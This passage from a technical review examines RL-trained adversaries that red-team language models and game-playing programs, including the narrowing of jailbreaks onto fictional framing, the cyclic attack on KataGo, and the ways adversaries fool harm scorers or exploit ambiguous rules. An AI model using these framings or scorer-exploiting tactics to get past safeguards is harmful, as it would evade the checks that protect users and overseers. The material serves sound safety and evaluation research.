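Most of the adversary's attacks presented the harmful request as material for a novel or other fiction. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favours any framing that works reliably and gives no credit for finding an alternative. But the adversary also received a shaping reward for following the strategy in its instructions, and they didn't train it on several different sets of instructions, so the shaping reward could have caused some of the narrowing.

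### Steady token entropy, same strategy

They tried two fixes, both meant to keep the adversary's choice of tokens random. The first was an entropy bonus on the opening five tokens, applied only when entropy fell below a threshold. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the updates so that the two effects cancel. The table compares adversaries trained for 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1, each writing eight attacks per request.

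| Measure | No repair | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Shared wording (SelfBLEU) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO held token entropy steady without reducing success, but the adversary kept using the same fictional framing. The entropy bonus produced a wider range of fictional and professional pretexts, but lowered the success rate by about ten points. It was also hard to tune, because raising its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacks incoherent.

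Token entropy is a poor measure of how varied an adversary's strategies are, because each attack contains many tokens. Suppose an adversary writes 100-token attacks with an average entropy of 1 nat per token, or 100 nats in total. If it chose evenly among five attack families instead of always using one, the total would rise by only log 5, about 1.6 nats, or 0.016 nats per token. Varying the wording can raise entropy by much more.

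Entropy was already fairly stable in this test, so OPEFO never rescaled an update by more than about 12%. A stronger intervention might have had more effect. The table also lacks figures for the untrained adversary, so it doesn't show how much variety training had removed.

### The same narrowing with a reward for success alone

Tava also built the adversary on Qwen2.5-14B, but rewarded it only for success and left strategies out of its instructions. It trained the victim, a smaller model called Phi-4-mini, to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers the victim had given. Each of the three runs used a different random seed and updated the adversary 24 times and the victim 12 times.

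After each update, the adversary wrote eight attacks on each of 26 requests that weren't used for training. Let *d*_b(*u*) be the average distance between the embeddings of the attacks on request *b* after update *u*. Diversity retention, the measure of spread introduced earlier, is then

retention(*u*) = Σ *d*_b(*u*) / Σ *d*_b(0)

where the sums run over the requests and update 0 is the untrained adversary. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last update, so retention was 0.60. Adding up the distances before dividing gives more weight to the requests whose attacks were most varied at the start.

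After training, a new set of attacks from the adversaries gave retention of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The first attack succeeded on 85%, 58% and 77% of requests, up from 4% or less.

In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, with retention reaching 1.41 after one update in the first run and 1.66 after two updates in the second. The theory allows for an early rise, but the runs differed so much in their first few updates that chance may also have contributed.

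Tava decided to stop training partly because of the results, taking the budget into account but making the decision after seeing retention clearly below 0.75 in all three runs at update 22. Retention could change considerably between updates. In one run it had risen from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates, so stopping at a low point could exaggerate the loss. This makes it less certain that each adversary had a lasting loss of more than a quarter of its variety, but it probably doesn't explain a fall of 37% to 39% in every run.

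Attack length explains part of the fall. By the end, the attacks were 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as at the start, and longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which removes about a fifth of the loss.

Retention is also a poor measure of how many attack families remain. Across all runs, fictional and hypothetical framings grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, according to automatic labels. The first and third runs ended with almost the same retention, 0.64 and 0.62, but this family made up 79% of successes in the first run, while four families each made up between 17% and 32% in the third.

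### Freezing the victim did not preserve variety

When a victim learns to refuse some attacks, fewer attacks work for the adversary, so co-training itself might cause the narrowing. To test this, Tava trained three more adversaries from the same random seed. The first had a co-trained victim, the second had a frozen one, and the third had a co-trained victim but half the learning rate. The success rates below are all against the untrained victim.

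| Measure | Co-trained | Frozen victim | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success rate after 12 updates | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Success rate after 24 updates | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |
| First update with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |

The adversary trained against the frozen victim narrowed first, so narrowing doesn't require the victim to learn. By update 24, the frozen and co-trained runs had similar retention. Tava concludes that updating the victim delayed the narrowing by about six updates but didn't prevent it.

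The size of the delay is uncertain because there was only one run of each kind. The frozen and co-trained runs had identical settings until the victim's first update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 by then. The co-trained run was also unusually varied. In the three earlier runs, retention after 12 updates was between 0.70 and 0.76. If the frozen run were compared with those instead, the gap would be between 0.20 and 0.26 rather than about 0.40.

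The run with half the learning rate seems to have preserved variety best, but it had also learned less, so Tava compared the adversaries at points where 40% to 50% of their attacks succeeded. Average retention was 0.93 with co-training, 0.68 with the frozen victim and 0.75 at half the learning rate. The averages each cover at most four points in training, but they suggest that the slower adversary stayed varied for longer mainly because it took longer to succeed.

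*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a larger benefit from co-training. One model played both adversary and victim, and wrote a private plan before each turn. Another model sorted its attacks into 35 tactics. When the adversary trained against a fixed victim, 86.3% of its attacks used one tactic, but with a co-trained victim no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

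Co-training alone didn't produce this benefit. Without the private plans, the co-trained adversary wrote the least varied attacks of all. The comparison also favours co-training because Liu and colleagues didn't compare equally successful adversaries. The co-trained adversary succeeded less often as its victim improved, while the other adversary kept a high success rate against its fixed victim.

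### Training against many victims

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe similar problems at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*. In their preliminary experiments, an adversary co-trained with a single victim often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, and collapse was more likely when only the adversary learned. They found that training against many victims, each robust to different attacks, encouraged the adversary to look for each one's particular weaknesses. They give no figures for attack diversity, but when they trained an adversary against nine frozen victims, attacks that beat one didn't always work on the other eight.

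Training against several victims could widen the range of attacks without any change to the reward formula, because the attack family that works best on one victim may fail on another. But the adversary has to be able to tell the victims apart. Otherwise, its best policy would be to always use the family with the highest average success rate. Wallace and colleagues let their adversary try attacks on the victim before submitting one, so it could find out what that victim was vulnerable to.

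### Successful attacks were less varied from the start

Tava's explanation of the narrowing is that some attacks succeed more often than others, and a reward for success alone then makes those attacks more common. There is good evidence for the first claim.

In the three earlier runs, Tava compared the average distance between successful attacks with the average distance between all valid attacks on the same requests. The successful attacks were closer together on average in all 72 updates, but these comparisons come from only three adversaries, so they are not independent. In the three later runs, the average distance between successful attacks was 70% to 93% of the average for all valid attacks.

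They also aren't evidence that the reward caused the narrowing. In the theoretical example, three families succeed 60%, 50% and 10% of the time. If the adversary uses them equally, two random attacks come from the same family 33% of the time, and two random successes do 43% of the time. Successes are therefore less varied than attempts whenever the families' success rates differ, even if the adversary never learns. Successes were already less varied than attempts in the first set of attacks, which the adversary wrote before any training.

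Tava next tested whether attacks resembling earlier successes also worked, by matching each attack to the most similar one on the same request from the previous round. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often in the first half of training and 10 to 14 points more often in the second. The advantage was about as large with a frozen victim, and it didn't shrink noticeably after a co-trained victim had just learned from earlier successes. However, each victim update was only about 12 optimisation steps, and more thorough training might have blocked similar attacks.

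The adversary seems to have moved towards these successes. Early in the co-trained run, 13.4% of attacks had an earlier success as their nearest neighbour, compared with 9.3% expected by chance. In the last four rounds, between 83% and 88% of its attacks began with the same four words. Late in training, attacks with the most common opening succeeded about 62% of the time, and the others had become rare even though they still succeeded about 52% of the time.

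The group-relative advantage explains this pressure. If 85% of attacks succeed 62% of the time and the rest 52%, the overall success rate is 60.5% and the standard deviation is about 0.49. In a large group, the less common attacks then have an average advantage of (0.52 − 0.605)/0.49, or about −0.17, and the common ones about +0.03. At around this stage, Tava recorded averages of −0.12 to −0.18 for the less common attacks and close to zero for the common ones. This match is unsurprising, since the algorithm calculates advantages from successes. It confirms which attacks training favoured, but not how much their probabilities changed.

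### How strong is the case against the reward?

Tava didn't measure the probability of the same attacks before and after an update, which would have been a direct test. An indirect test is possible because, if the explanation is right, a family that is over-represented among the successes should have a larger share of the next round's attacks. The correlation was 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01 in the three earlier runs, and 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30 in the three later runs. The earlier figures give the explanation little support, although they come from small groups of attacks on individual requests, so noise may have hidden a real effect.

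A bigger problem is that all six runs used the same reward, so they can't separate the effect of rewarding only success from the effect of the learning algorithm. The model that GX-Chen and colleagues trained nearly always settled on one of two equally rewarded answers. An adversary's attacks might narrow in the same way even if they all worked equally well.

The KL penalty didn't vary either. Suppose two families of attacks start out equally common, and one succeeds ten percentage points more often. At Tava's weight of 0.005, the theoretical formula gives the more successful family a share *e*²⁰, or about 500 million, times the other's. The penalty therefore offered almost no protection against narrowing. A moderately higher weight may not be enough, because Bullwinkel and colleagues used 0.1 and their adversary still narrowed.

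The same classifier judged every attack and nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the more successful attacks may have exploited a bias in the classifier instead of a weakness in the victim. The retention figures also depend on a single embedding model. A measure based on three-word sequences showed no comparable narrowing, but the attacks shared so few of these sequences that the measure could hardly have detected any narrowing.

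### Explanations the records exclude

The records rule out several other explanations as the main cause of the narrowing. One is that the 512 attacks chosen for each update happened to be less varied than the rest. Their variety was between 98% and 101% of that of all valid attacks, so the selection had almost no effect on variety.

The adversary could narrow without very large updates. The run with half the learning rate had only small updates and still lost 29.5% of its spread. In other runs, a few updates moved the adversary far from its starting model, and the largest of these occurred in the run with the frozen victim, before it narrowed. These large updates may have helped the other runs narrow sooner.

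Attack length explains only part of the fall in retention. After adjusting for length, retention at update 24 was 0.68 with co-training, 0.57 with the frozen victim and 0.84 at half the learning rate. The adjustment removed nearly half of the fall in the run at half the learning rate, but only about a tenth in the run with the frozen victim.

The large advantage that GRPO gives to the only success in a group may have influenced the early direction of training, but it doesn't account for the later narrowing. In the first three updates of the earlier runs, groups with only one success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive advantage. In the last three updates, they supplied less than 8%, and the attacks were still narrowing.

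Attacks also narrowed within families. In one earlier run, the average distance between attacks of the same family on the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130, although the attacks became more evenly spread across families.

### An experiment that would settle it

To test whether the reward causes the narrowing, an experimenter would have to change only the reward. One adversary could train on real successes, and another on the same number of successes assigned at random among the sixteen attacks on each request. The second adversary would get advantages of the same size, but they wouldn't depend on whether an attack worked. If both adversaries narrowed equally, the learning algorithm would be the likely cause. If only the first narrowed, the cause would be the reward for real successes.

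Tava proposes a third version that also rewards differences between attacks. This version would have to preserve more variety at the same success rate, and each version would need several runs.

Tava also suggests measuring how each update changes the probability of a fixed set of attacks, which would provide the missing evidence connecting advantage to behaviour. A second scorer and human checks could show whether the classifier had favoured certain attacks. Trying the same attacks on another victim could show whether their advantage came from a weakness in Phi-4-mini.

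## Experiments that send the adversary back to earlier successes

Tava's adversaries moved towards attacks that resembled their earlier successes, although the reward did not favour resemblance. These attacks worked more often than others. A designer can also push an adversary towards its earlier successes on purpose. The adversary may then not have to rediscover a promising approach in every episode, but it may also stop trying anything else.

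Researchers send an adversary back to its earlier successes in three ways. Suppose the blocker in You Shall Not Pass has tripped the runner once. The designer can give the blocker extra reward for returning to the positions it went through in that episode, train it by imitation to repeat the actions it took there, or use restarts, so that new episodes begin partway through the successful one.

Extra reward changes how much each attack earns, so it can make a weaker attack family the best choice. A set-up bonus that the designer never subtracts later can have the same effect. Imitation and restarts don't change the reward. Imitation pushes the adversary towards recorded actions, but ordinary training can still pull it towards a better attack if it tries one. Restarts change only the situations in which the adversary practises.

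### Extra reward for resembling past runs

Gangwani, Liu and Peng (2018), in *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies*, call their method self-imitation, but it works by adding a reward. The agent stores its ten highest-scoring episodes so far. Neural networks then estimate how often each combination of state and action occurs in those episodes, *d*(past), and how often it occurs in the agent's current behaviour, *d*(now). The extra reward is

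−log [*d*(now) / (*d*(now) + *d*(past))]

An action earns 2.3 if it is nine times as common in the stored episodes as in current behaviour, 0.69 if it is equally common in both, and 0.11 if it is nine times as common in current behaviour. In most of the tests, this reward had a weight of 0.8 and the task's own reward a weight of 0.2.

The agents were simulated robots learning to move, with no victim. When they received their whole score at the end of each episode, the extra reward raised a humanoid's average score from 532 to 3,602 and a hopper's from 354 to 2,618. When they received the task's reward at every step, the gains were smaller, and ordinary training did better on two of the six tasks. Much of the benefit therefore came from turning one late score into guidance at every step, as a shaping reward does.

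A drawback of guiding an agent by its own past is that an action missing from the stored episodes earns almost nothing, however promising it is, until an episode containing it scores well enough to enter the top ten. An adversary trained this way would probably get better at the attacks it already had, but experiments on walking robots are only indirect evidence of that.

### Copying past successes

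Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, train the agent to copy its own actions directly. The agent stores every episode, and for a stored action *a* in state *s* that led to a return of *R*, training reduces

−log *π*(*a* | *s*) × max(*R* − *V*(*s*), 0)

where *V*(*s*) is the return the agent now expects from that state. Reducing this quantity makes the action more probable, and the push is stronger the further the result exceeded expectations. If the agent expected 0.3 and got 1, the weight is 0.7. Once it expects 0.95, the weight falls to 0.05, so copying fades as success becomes routine. Stored actions that led to less than the agent expects have no effect.

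Oh and colleagues argue that copying its own past successes can help an agent explore. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to pick up a key before opening a door. An agent trained with a standard algorithm often picked up the key by chance but never learned to do so reliably. With self-imitation, the agent soon fetched the key consistently and could then explore further. Suppose random play finds the key in one episode in 100, and a player with the key opens the door one time in 100. Learning to fetch the key every time would then raise the rate of opening the door from about one episode in 10,000 to about one in 100.

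The self-imitating agent scored higher than three published agents with novelty bonuses on six of seven Atari games known for being hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 2,500 and the best of the three scored 273. The published agents used other learning algorithms, so this isn't a clean comparison of copying with novelty. Oh and colleagues also tested their algorithm with and without copying on 49 games, and copying helped on 35. But the scores varied a lot with the set-up. In that larger test, which used a different replay setting, the self-imitating agent scored 1,100 instead of 2,500 in Montezuma's Revenge, and 661 instead of 8,684 in Private Eye, another of the hard games.

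An agent can't learn by imitating its own successes until it has had one. In the game Venture, the self-imitating agent never scored during training, while an agent with a novelty bonus reached 1,400 points. An adversary that has never beaten its victim would likewise have no success to imitate.

Self-imitation can also mislead an adversary when an attack succeeds by luck. The mathematical argument for the method assumes that the agent could achieve a stored return again, which is a safe assumption only if the same actions always lead to the same result. An attack on a chatbot may work once and fail nine times. Self-imitation copies the success and ignores the failures, although the ordinary training that runs alongside it still counts them. Over many rounds, copying successful attacks also favours whichever family of attacks succeeds most often, as the earlier calculation showed.

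### Settling for the nearer goal

Self-imitation is meant to let one success lead to the next. Oh and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't, using a small grid with a key, a door and a treasure. Without distractions, self-imitating agents were among the fastest to learn the whole sequence. The researchers then put two apples near the start, each worth one point, and gave the agent 50 steps. Many agents learned to collect only the apples. Only agents that combined self-imitation with a bonus for rarely visited states consistently learned to collect everything.

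Gangwani and colleagues built a maze with two goals. The nearer goal gave 1 point for every step the agent spent there, and the farther one, behind a wall, gave 10. They trained eight self-imitating agents separately, and the agents got stuck at the nearer goal. Their stored episodes had filled up with trips to that goal, so the extra reward for self-imitation kept sending them back.

Agents trained without the extra reward behaved much the same way in the maze. The experiment therefore shows that self-imitation didn't help the agents escape, but it isn't good evidence that emphasis on past successes narrows a search.

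Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Policies with Soft Self-Generated Guidance*, found the same pattern in a larger maze, where an apple was worth 2 points and a treasure 10. Agents trained with PPO settled for the apple whether or not they also copied their past successes. PPO with a bonus for rarely visited places reached the treasure, but its training was less stable. Copying was unlikely to help here because the episode ended as soon as the agent collected anything. Unlike the key in Montezuma's Revenge, the apple could not be a step toward a later reward.

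A successful attack usually ends the episode too, so an adversary that copies complete attacks is more like an agent that goes back for the apple. An adversary that copies a set-up shared by several attacks is more like one that fetches the key.

### Pushing agents apart

To solve the two-goal maze, Gangwani and colleagues trained the eight agents as a group. Each update moved an agent towards higher reward and away from other agents that visited similar states and took similar actions. The push away from other agents weakened as training went on. The group covered more of the maze, and several agents reached the better goal.

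Pushing the agents apart also gave them better episodes to imitate. In one task, a hopping robot earned a small bonus for staying upright, but it earned a reward for speed only after it had travelled a certain distance. When the agents trained separately, every stored "success" showed the robot standing in place and collecting the bonus. Agents that pushed one another apart found good episodes sooner and ended with higher scores.

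Gangwani and colleagues scored each group by its best agent, but a tester could keep all eight. If the eight agents had learned different attacks, together they would have better coverage than any one of them. The attacks might not differ, though, since two blockers could lie in different places and beat the runner in the same way.

Wang and colleagues also use a team of agents that push one another apart, but they treat past runs as loose guidance instead of something to copy. Their method, POSE, compares the agent's route with the closest stored route and applies

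penalty = 0 if the distance is at most *δ*, and *σ* × distance otherwise

where *δ* is the permitted distance and *σ* sets the size of the penalty. In the maze experiments, the distance depends on where the agent went and not on the actions it chose, so the agent is free to vary its route within a corridor around the old one. The stored routes needn't have reached a goal. A route that ended partway there can still be useful.

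POSE reached the treasure in the large maze. In another maze, a simulated swimmer could earn 200 points at one goal or 500 at the other. After fewer than 200 rounds of training, POSE reached the 500-point goal almost every time, while PPO, with or without self-imitation, often ended up at the 200-point goal. But POSE uses both loose guidance and a team, and those methods use neither, so these comparisons don't show which of the two made the difference. The guidance also depends on better routes lying close to the stored ones. If the best route starts in the opposite direction, a corridor around the old route doesn't help, and the agents have to rely on being pushed apart.

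### Go-Explore's archive

An agent that learns by imitation has to become good at reaching an old position before it can explore from there. Go-Explore, an algorithm that set records on Montezuma's Revenge, skips that step by keeping an archive of places it has reached and how it got there. It repeats these steps:

1. Choose an entry from the archive.
2. Return to it by replaying the recorded actions exactly.
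3. Explore from there.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace an old entry if the new route to it scores better or is shorter.

This phase requires no learning, and the search can return to thousands of places instead of the few that one policy favours. But the method needs a simulator in which the same actions always have the same result. The second step would fail on a chatbot that answers the same request differently each time, unless the tester fixed its randomness or restored the saved conversation.

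*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* adapts the algorithm to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search can't see the simulator's internal state, so each archive entry stands for a time step and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. The chance of choosing an entry is proportional to

value × (1 + 0.10/√(times chosen) + 0.30/√(times seen))

apart from some small constants, one of which prevents division by zero. The value is an estimate of how well the search can do from that entry. If two entries have the same value, one that the search has seen once and never chosen is about four times as likely to be picked as one it has seen and chosen 100 times. Go-Explore therefore combines emphasis on past successes with a preference for novelty, and its results can't be credited to restarts alone.

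### Finding crashes without a distance reward

The Go-Explore experiments tested whether a search could find likely crashes without the distance term in the stress-testing reward. They compared Go-Explore with Monte Carlo tree search and a neural-network adversary trained with PPO, giving each method the same budget in three versions of the crossing.

| Version | Distance term | Pedestrian's distance from the centre of the car's lane | Time steps | PPO adversary | Tree search | Go-Explore |
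|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 4 m | 50 of 0.10 s | Found the likeliest crash | Found crashes | Found crashes, but did worst |
| Medium | No | 6 m | 50 of 0.10 s | Found none | Found the likeliest crash | Found crashes |
| Hard | No | 6 m | 100 of 0.05 s | Found none | Found none | Found crashes |

Go-Explore was the only method that worked in all three versions, but it had the best result only in the hard one. The hard version has the same starting positions and duration as the medium one and differs only in having twice as many steps, so a crash needs a longer sequence of suitable disturbances. Many short random accelerations also cancel out more than a few long ones, so a pedestrian moving at random probably strays less from the normal path.

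A second phase refined the crash each method had found. It placed a neural-network adversary one step before the crash and trained it to cause a crash from there, then moved the starting point back one step at a time until the adversary began from the opening position. This made the crashes more likely in every case, and on the easy version it brought the PPO and tree-search results close to the best possible score. The batches in this phase were ten times as large as in the first, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra simulation.

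The first phase restarts from positions in the archive to spread the search widely, while the second phase keeps returning to one crash to look for a likelier version of it. A tester interested in coverage would therefore want to run the second phase separately on several different crashes.

The experiment doesn't show whether Go-Explore found more kinds of crash, because it measured only how likely the best one was. It also used a single pedestrian crossing, and the paper reports no repeat runs.

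### The best overall or the best of each kind

Going back to earlier successes can narrow a search, depending partly on which successes the designer keeps. A list of the top-scoring attempts, like Gangwani and colleagues' ten episodes, can fill up with versions of one attack. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which generates attacks on language models, instead keeps the best attack in each of many categories, so a new attack has to beat only the current entry in its own category.

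Suppose an adversary has found six attacks. Four come from the first family and succeed 62%, 60%, 59% and 58% of the time. One from the second family succeeds 50% of the time, and one from the third succeeds 10%.

| What the designer keeps | Success rates of the kept attacks | Families | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three top scorers | 62%, 60%, 59% | 1 | 60% |
| The best in each family | 62%, 50%, 10% | 3 | 41% |

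If the adversary starts equally often from each attack in the archive, one-third of new attempts start from the third family. This lowers the success rate, at least until the adversary improves the weaker attacks.

How varied an archive is depends on how its categories are defined. In the driving experiment, a situation with a pedestrian in front of the car and one with the pedestrian still on the pavement could share an entry if the time step and the latest disturbance were the same, and the search would keep only one of them. With language models, if the categories are topics, one trick reworded for each topic can instead fill the whole archive.

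### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. It searches ahead before each move, and the number of visits in a search is roughly the number of positions it considers. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits or more.

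*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) trained an adversary to win games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned to let KataGo build a ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones. KataGo didn't detect when the ring was in danger, and the adversary surrounded and captured it. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% at ten million. The adversary was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it.

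KataGo's developer then started a small share of the program's training games from positions like those in the attack, and the resulting versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues built a second defended program, v9, by alternately training the victim and the adversary for nine rounds. They then attacked both kinds of defended program with new adversaries, each trained from a saved version of an older one.

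Continuing from a saved version of the adversary is another way of going back, but it restores the adversary's policy rather than a position in a game. Tseng and colleagues also loaded the old adversary's training games, so the new one learned partly from those games at first. Newer games replaced them as training went on.

### Similar goals, different starting points

According to the paper's introduction, the old adversary won 0% of its games against a defended KataGo, but after retraining it won 92% with only a slight variant of its old strategy. The introduction doesn't give the victim's search budget for that figure, and most of the attacks work less well when the victim searches more. The table gives results with known victim search budgets. Every adversary in it used 600 visits, and the training column excludes the earlier training of the version each adversary started from.

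| Adversary | Started from | Victim | Further training, GPU-days | Attack | Win rate (victim's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Retrained cyclic adversary | KataGo, December 2023 | 1,098 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| Big | Retrained cyclic adversary | KataGo, May 2024 | 293 | Cyclic | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Gift | Early version, before the cyclic attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 1,697 | Gift | 91% (512) |
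| Atari | Early version, before the cyclic attack | v9 | 1,237 | Cyclic | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Stall | Original cyclic adversary | v9 | 211 | Cyclic | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) |

The gift adversary is the only one that found a new attack family. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo would normally capture a stone back, but the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position, so the adversary can rescue a group that had seemed lost. The gift adversary started from the first saved version of the 2023 adversary that could beat KataGo at one visit, before that adversary had learned the cyclic attack. The continuous adversary started from a later version and attacked the same victim, but found only another cyclic attack. This would be expected if starting from an adversary that has already learned an attack narrows the search.

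However, the two runs also differed in their opponents and rewards. The continuous adversary trained against a series of KataGo versions released over several months, while the gift adversary trained against only one. The gift adversary's reward changed partway through training because it had learned to drag games out to the move limit, where the training program scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues worried that it could win this way from positions it would lose if play continued, so they counted such games as losses. This cut the share of games reaching the limit from 59% to 22%. They later penalized these games more than ordinary losses, which cut the share to zero. These penalties, as well as the early start, may have contributed to the new attack.

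The atari and stall adversaries make a closer comparison because both attacked v9. Atari, named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, started from the same early version as the gift adversary. Stall started from the finished cyclic adversary. Both learned cyclic attacks that differed in detail, and both attacks almost stopped working at 4,096 visits. Starting from an early version therefore doesn't always lead to a new family of attacks. Stall received about a sixth as much further training as atari, but this compares whole runs, not the training each needed to reach the same win rate.

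The starting version can also affect the style of an attack. Tseng and colleagues noticed that atari still played like the early version, and that its training stalled although stronger attacks on v9 existed. The adversary that had continued from round to round, for example, won 59% of games against v9 at 4,096 visits. It used cyclic attacks in all nine rounds but varied the size and shape of the group inside the ring. Human players could defend against every variant in the same way, but a victim that had learned to stop one variant could still lose to the next.

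Adversaries may keep returning to the cyclic attack because it is the victims' biggest weakness, not because they have stopped searching. Tseng and colleagues trained another Go program with a different kind of neural network, and the original adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without retraining. After retraining, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The atari run is better evidence for this explanation because it began without the cyclic attack and still arrived at it.

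These results come from one run for each combination of start and victim, so they can't show how often an early start leads to something new. Measuring that would take several runs from each saved version against the same victim, with the same scoring rules and schedule of opponents.

### When going back narrows or widens the search

Where an adversary restarts matters because earlier moves may have ruled out some attacks. Suppose each of the three attack families needs its own set-up move. An adversary that restarts after the first family's set-up can only get better at that family. If it restarts just before the set-up, all three are still possible, and it has skipped any difficult steps they share. Restarting from a saved position therefore tends to widen the search when that position is hard to reach and leaves several attacks possible.

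The designer can also limit the damage by restarting from earlier successes in only some attempts. Suppose each attempt from the opening position has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding some other attack, and restarted attempts never find it. If all of 1,000 attempts begin from the opening, the adversary has a 63% chance of finding that attack at least once. The chance falls to 39% if half the attempts are restarts, and to zero if all of them are.

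Self-imitation has a further problem when the victim is trained alongside the adversary. Suppose the store holds an attack with a return of 1, but the victim has since learned to refuse it. As attacks fail, the adversary's expected return *V*(*s*) falls towards zero, so the weight *R* − *V*(*s*) rises towards 1. The adversary would then imitate the old attack most strongly after it had stopped working. The designer can prevent this by retesting stored attacks after each update of the victim, or by emptying the store, as Yun and colleagues do each time they retrain their victim.

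## What a trained adversary shows about robustness

A confirmed attack proves that the victim has a weakness. A search that finds nothing proves much less, because an adversary with a different reward or a larger budget might have succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that some red teaming serves only as an "existence proof", for which one good example is enough.

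Willison (2026), a software developer, says that 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection are no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would make a success rate above 0.05% unlikely. But that limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those 6,000, and a collapsed adversary draws nearly all its attacks from one family.

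### A repair that leaves the second weakness open

Suppose, as in the theoretical example, that three attack families succeed 60%, 50% and 10% of the time. An adversary rewarded only for success learns to use only the first. Engineers then fix that weakness completely and run the same adversary again. Its success rate falls from 60% to zero, although the second family still works half the time.

The table repeats the calculation for other adversaries, using the shares derived earlier. Only the adversary in the last row trains again after the repair.

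| Adversary | Success before the repair | Success after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 60% | 0% |
| KL penalty, *β* = 0.05 | 59% | 6% |
| Equal use of all three families | 40% | 20% |
| Sampling in proportion to reward | 52% | 22% |
| Reward alone, retrained after the repair | 60% | 50% |

Every row tests the same repair. A tester who saw only the first row would think the victim was now safe, but an attacker who can retrain has lost just ten percentage points. Similarly, a defended version of the Go program KataGo looked safe because it beat the old adversary every time, but it lost most games to that adversary once researchers had retrained it. Some evaluations therefore train a new attacker against each defence.

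### When the scorer is wrong

These figures assume that the scorer recognises every success and never credits a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the success rate that an imperfect scorer reports on average:

reported rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the scorer accepts, and FPR is the share of failures that it accepts. If the victim never fails, the reported rate is the FPR. In one of their examples, two systems both fail half the time and the scorer is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60% because the scorer's mistakes on the second system are more often false successes.

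Training can make the problem much worse, because fooling the scorer earns the same reward as beating the victim. Suppose a fourth family of attacks never makes the victim fail but fools the scorer 70% of the time. An adversary rewarded for success alone will use it on every attempt instead of the three real attacks. The reported success rate is then 70%, and the true rate is zero. If this family made up 1% of the failed attacks used to validate the scorer, it would have added only 0.7 percentage points to the measured false positive rate.

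Missed successes also change what the adversary learns. If the scorer recognises only one in five of the second family's successes, that family's average reward is 0.10, no more than the third's. Training then does little to steer the adversary towards the second family, even after the engineers have repaired the first weakness.

Real adversaries find such errors. One earlier adversary learned to ask for any script because its scorer checked only for code. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules. In one test that banned symbols, an attacker asked the victim to reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the reply as a violation. They give no reward for attacks that break the test's restrictions. When training GPT-Red to obtain forbidden content, they also reject requests that already contain the content and ask only for something like a translation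 of it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated scorers with 6,642 human labels, all for answers that one scorer had already called harmful. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of these answers harmful, or about 22%, though its text gives that percentage as the share judged harmless. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other scorers did only slightly better than chance on average. They would probably do better on a sample that included plain refusals, which are easier to judge.

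An attack can exploit scorer errors just by making many attempts. If the scorer wrongly counts one in 1,000 failed attempts as a success, 1,000 failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. One attack in the audit made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

The researchers correct a reported success rate by multiplying it by the scorer's precision, the share of claimed successes that are real. If the reported rate is 70% and people confirm 30 of 100 claimed successes, the corrected rate is 21%. This correction can't account for successes the scorer missed. The 100 cases also need to come from the adversary being tested, since another adversary may exploit different scorer errors.

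Another approach is to train the scorer alongside the adversary and the victim. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) does this and reports strong resistance to reward hacking. People would still need to check the scorer's decisions, because three models trained together could come to make the same mistake.

### False credit in tests of a bank's guardrails

Both kinds of false credit appear in work at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia on guardrails, which check a language model's inputs and outputs against a set of policies. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an adversary for 50 rounds, with 12 attacks on each of four goals per round. A scorer rated how well the victim had complied with the policy, from 0 to 1. The reward was

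*r* = 1 − *c*

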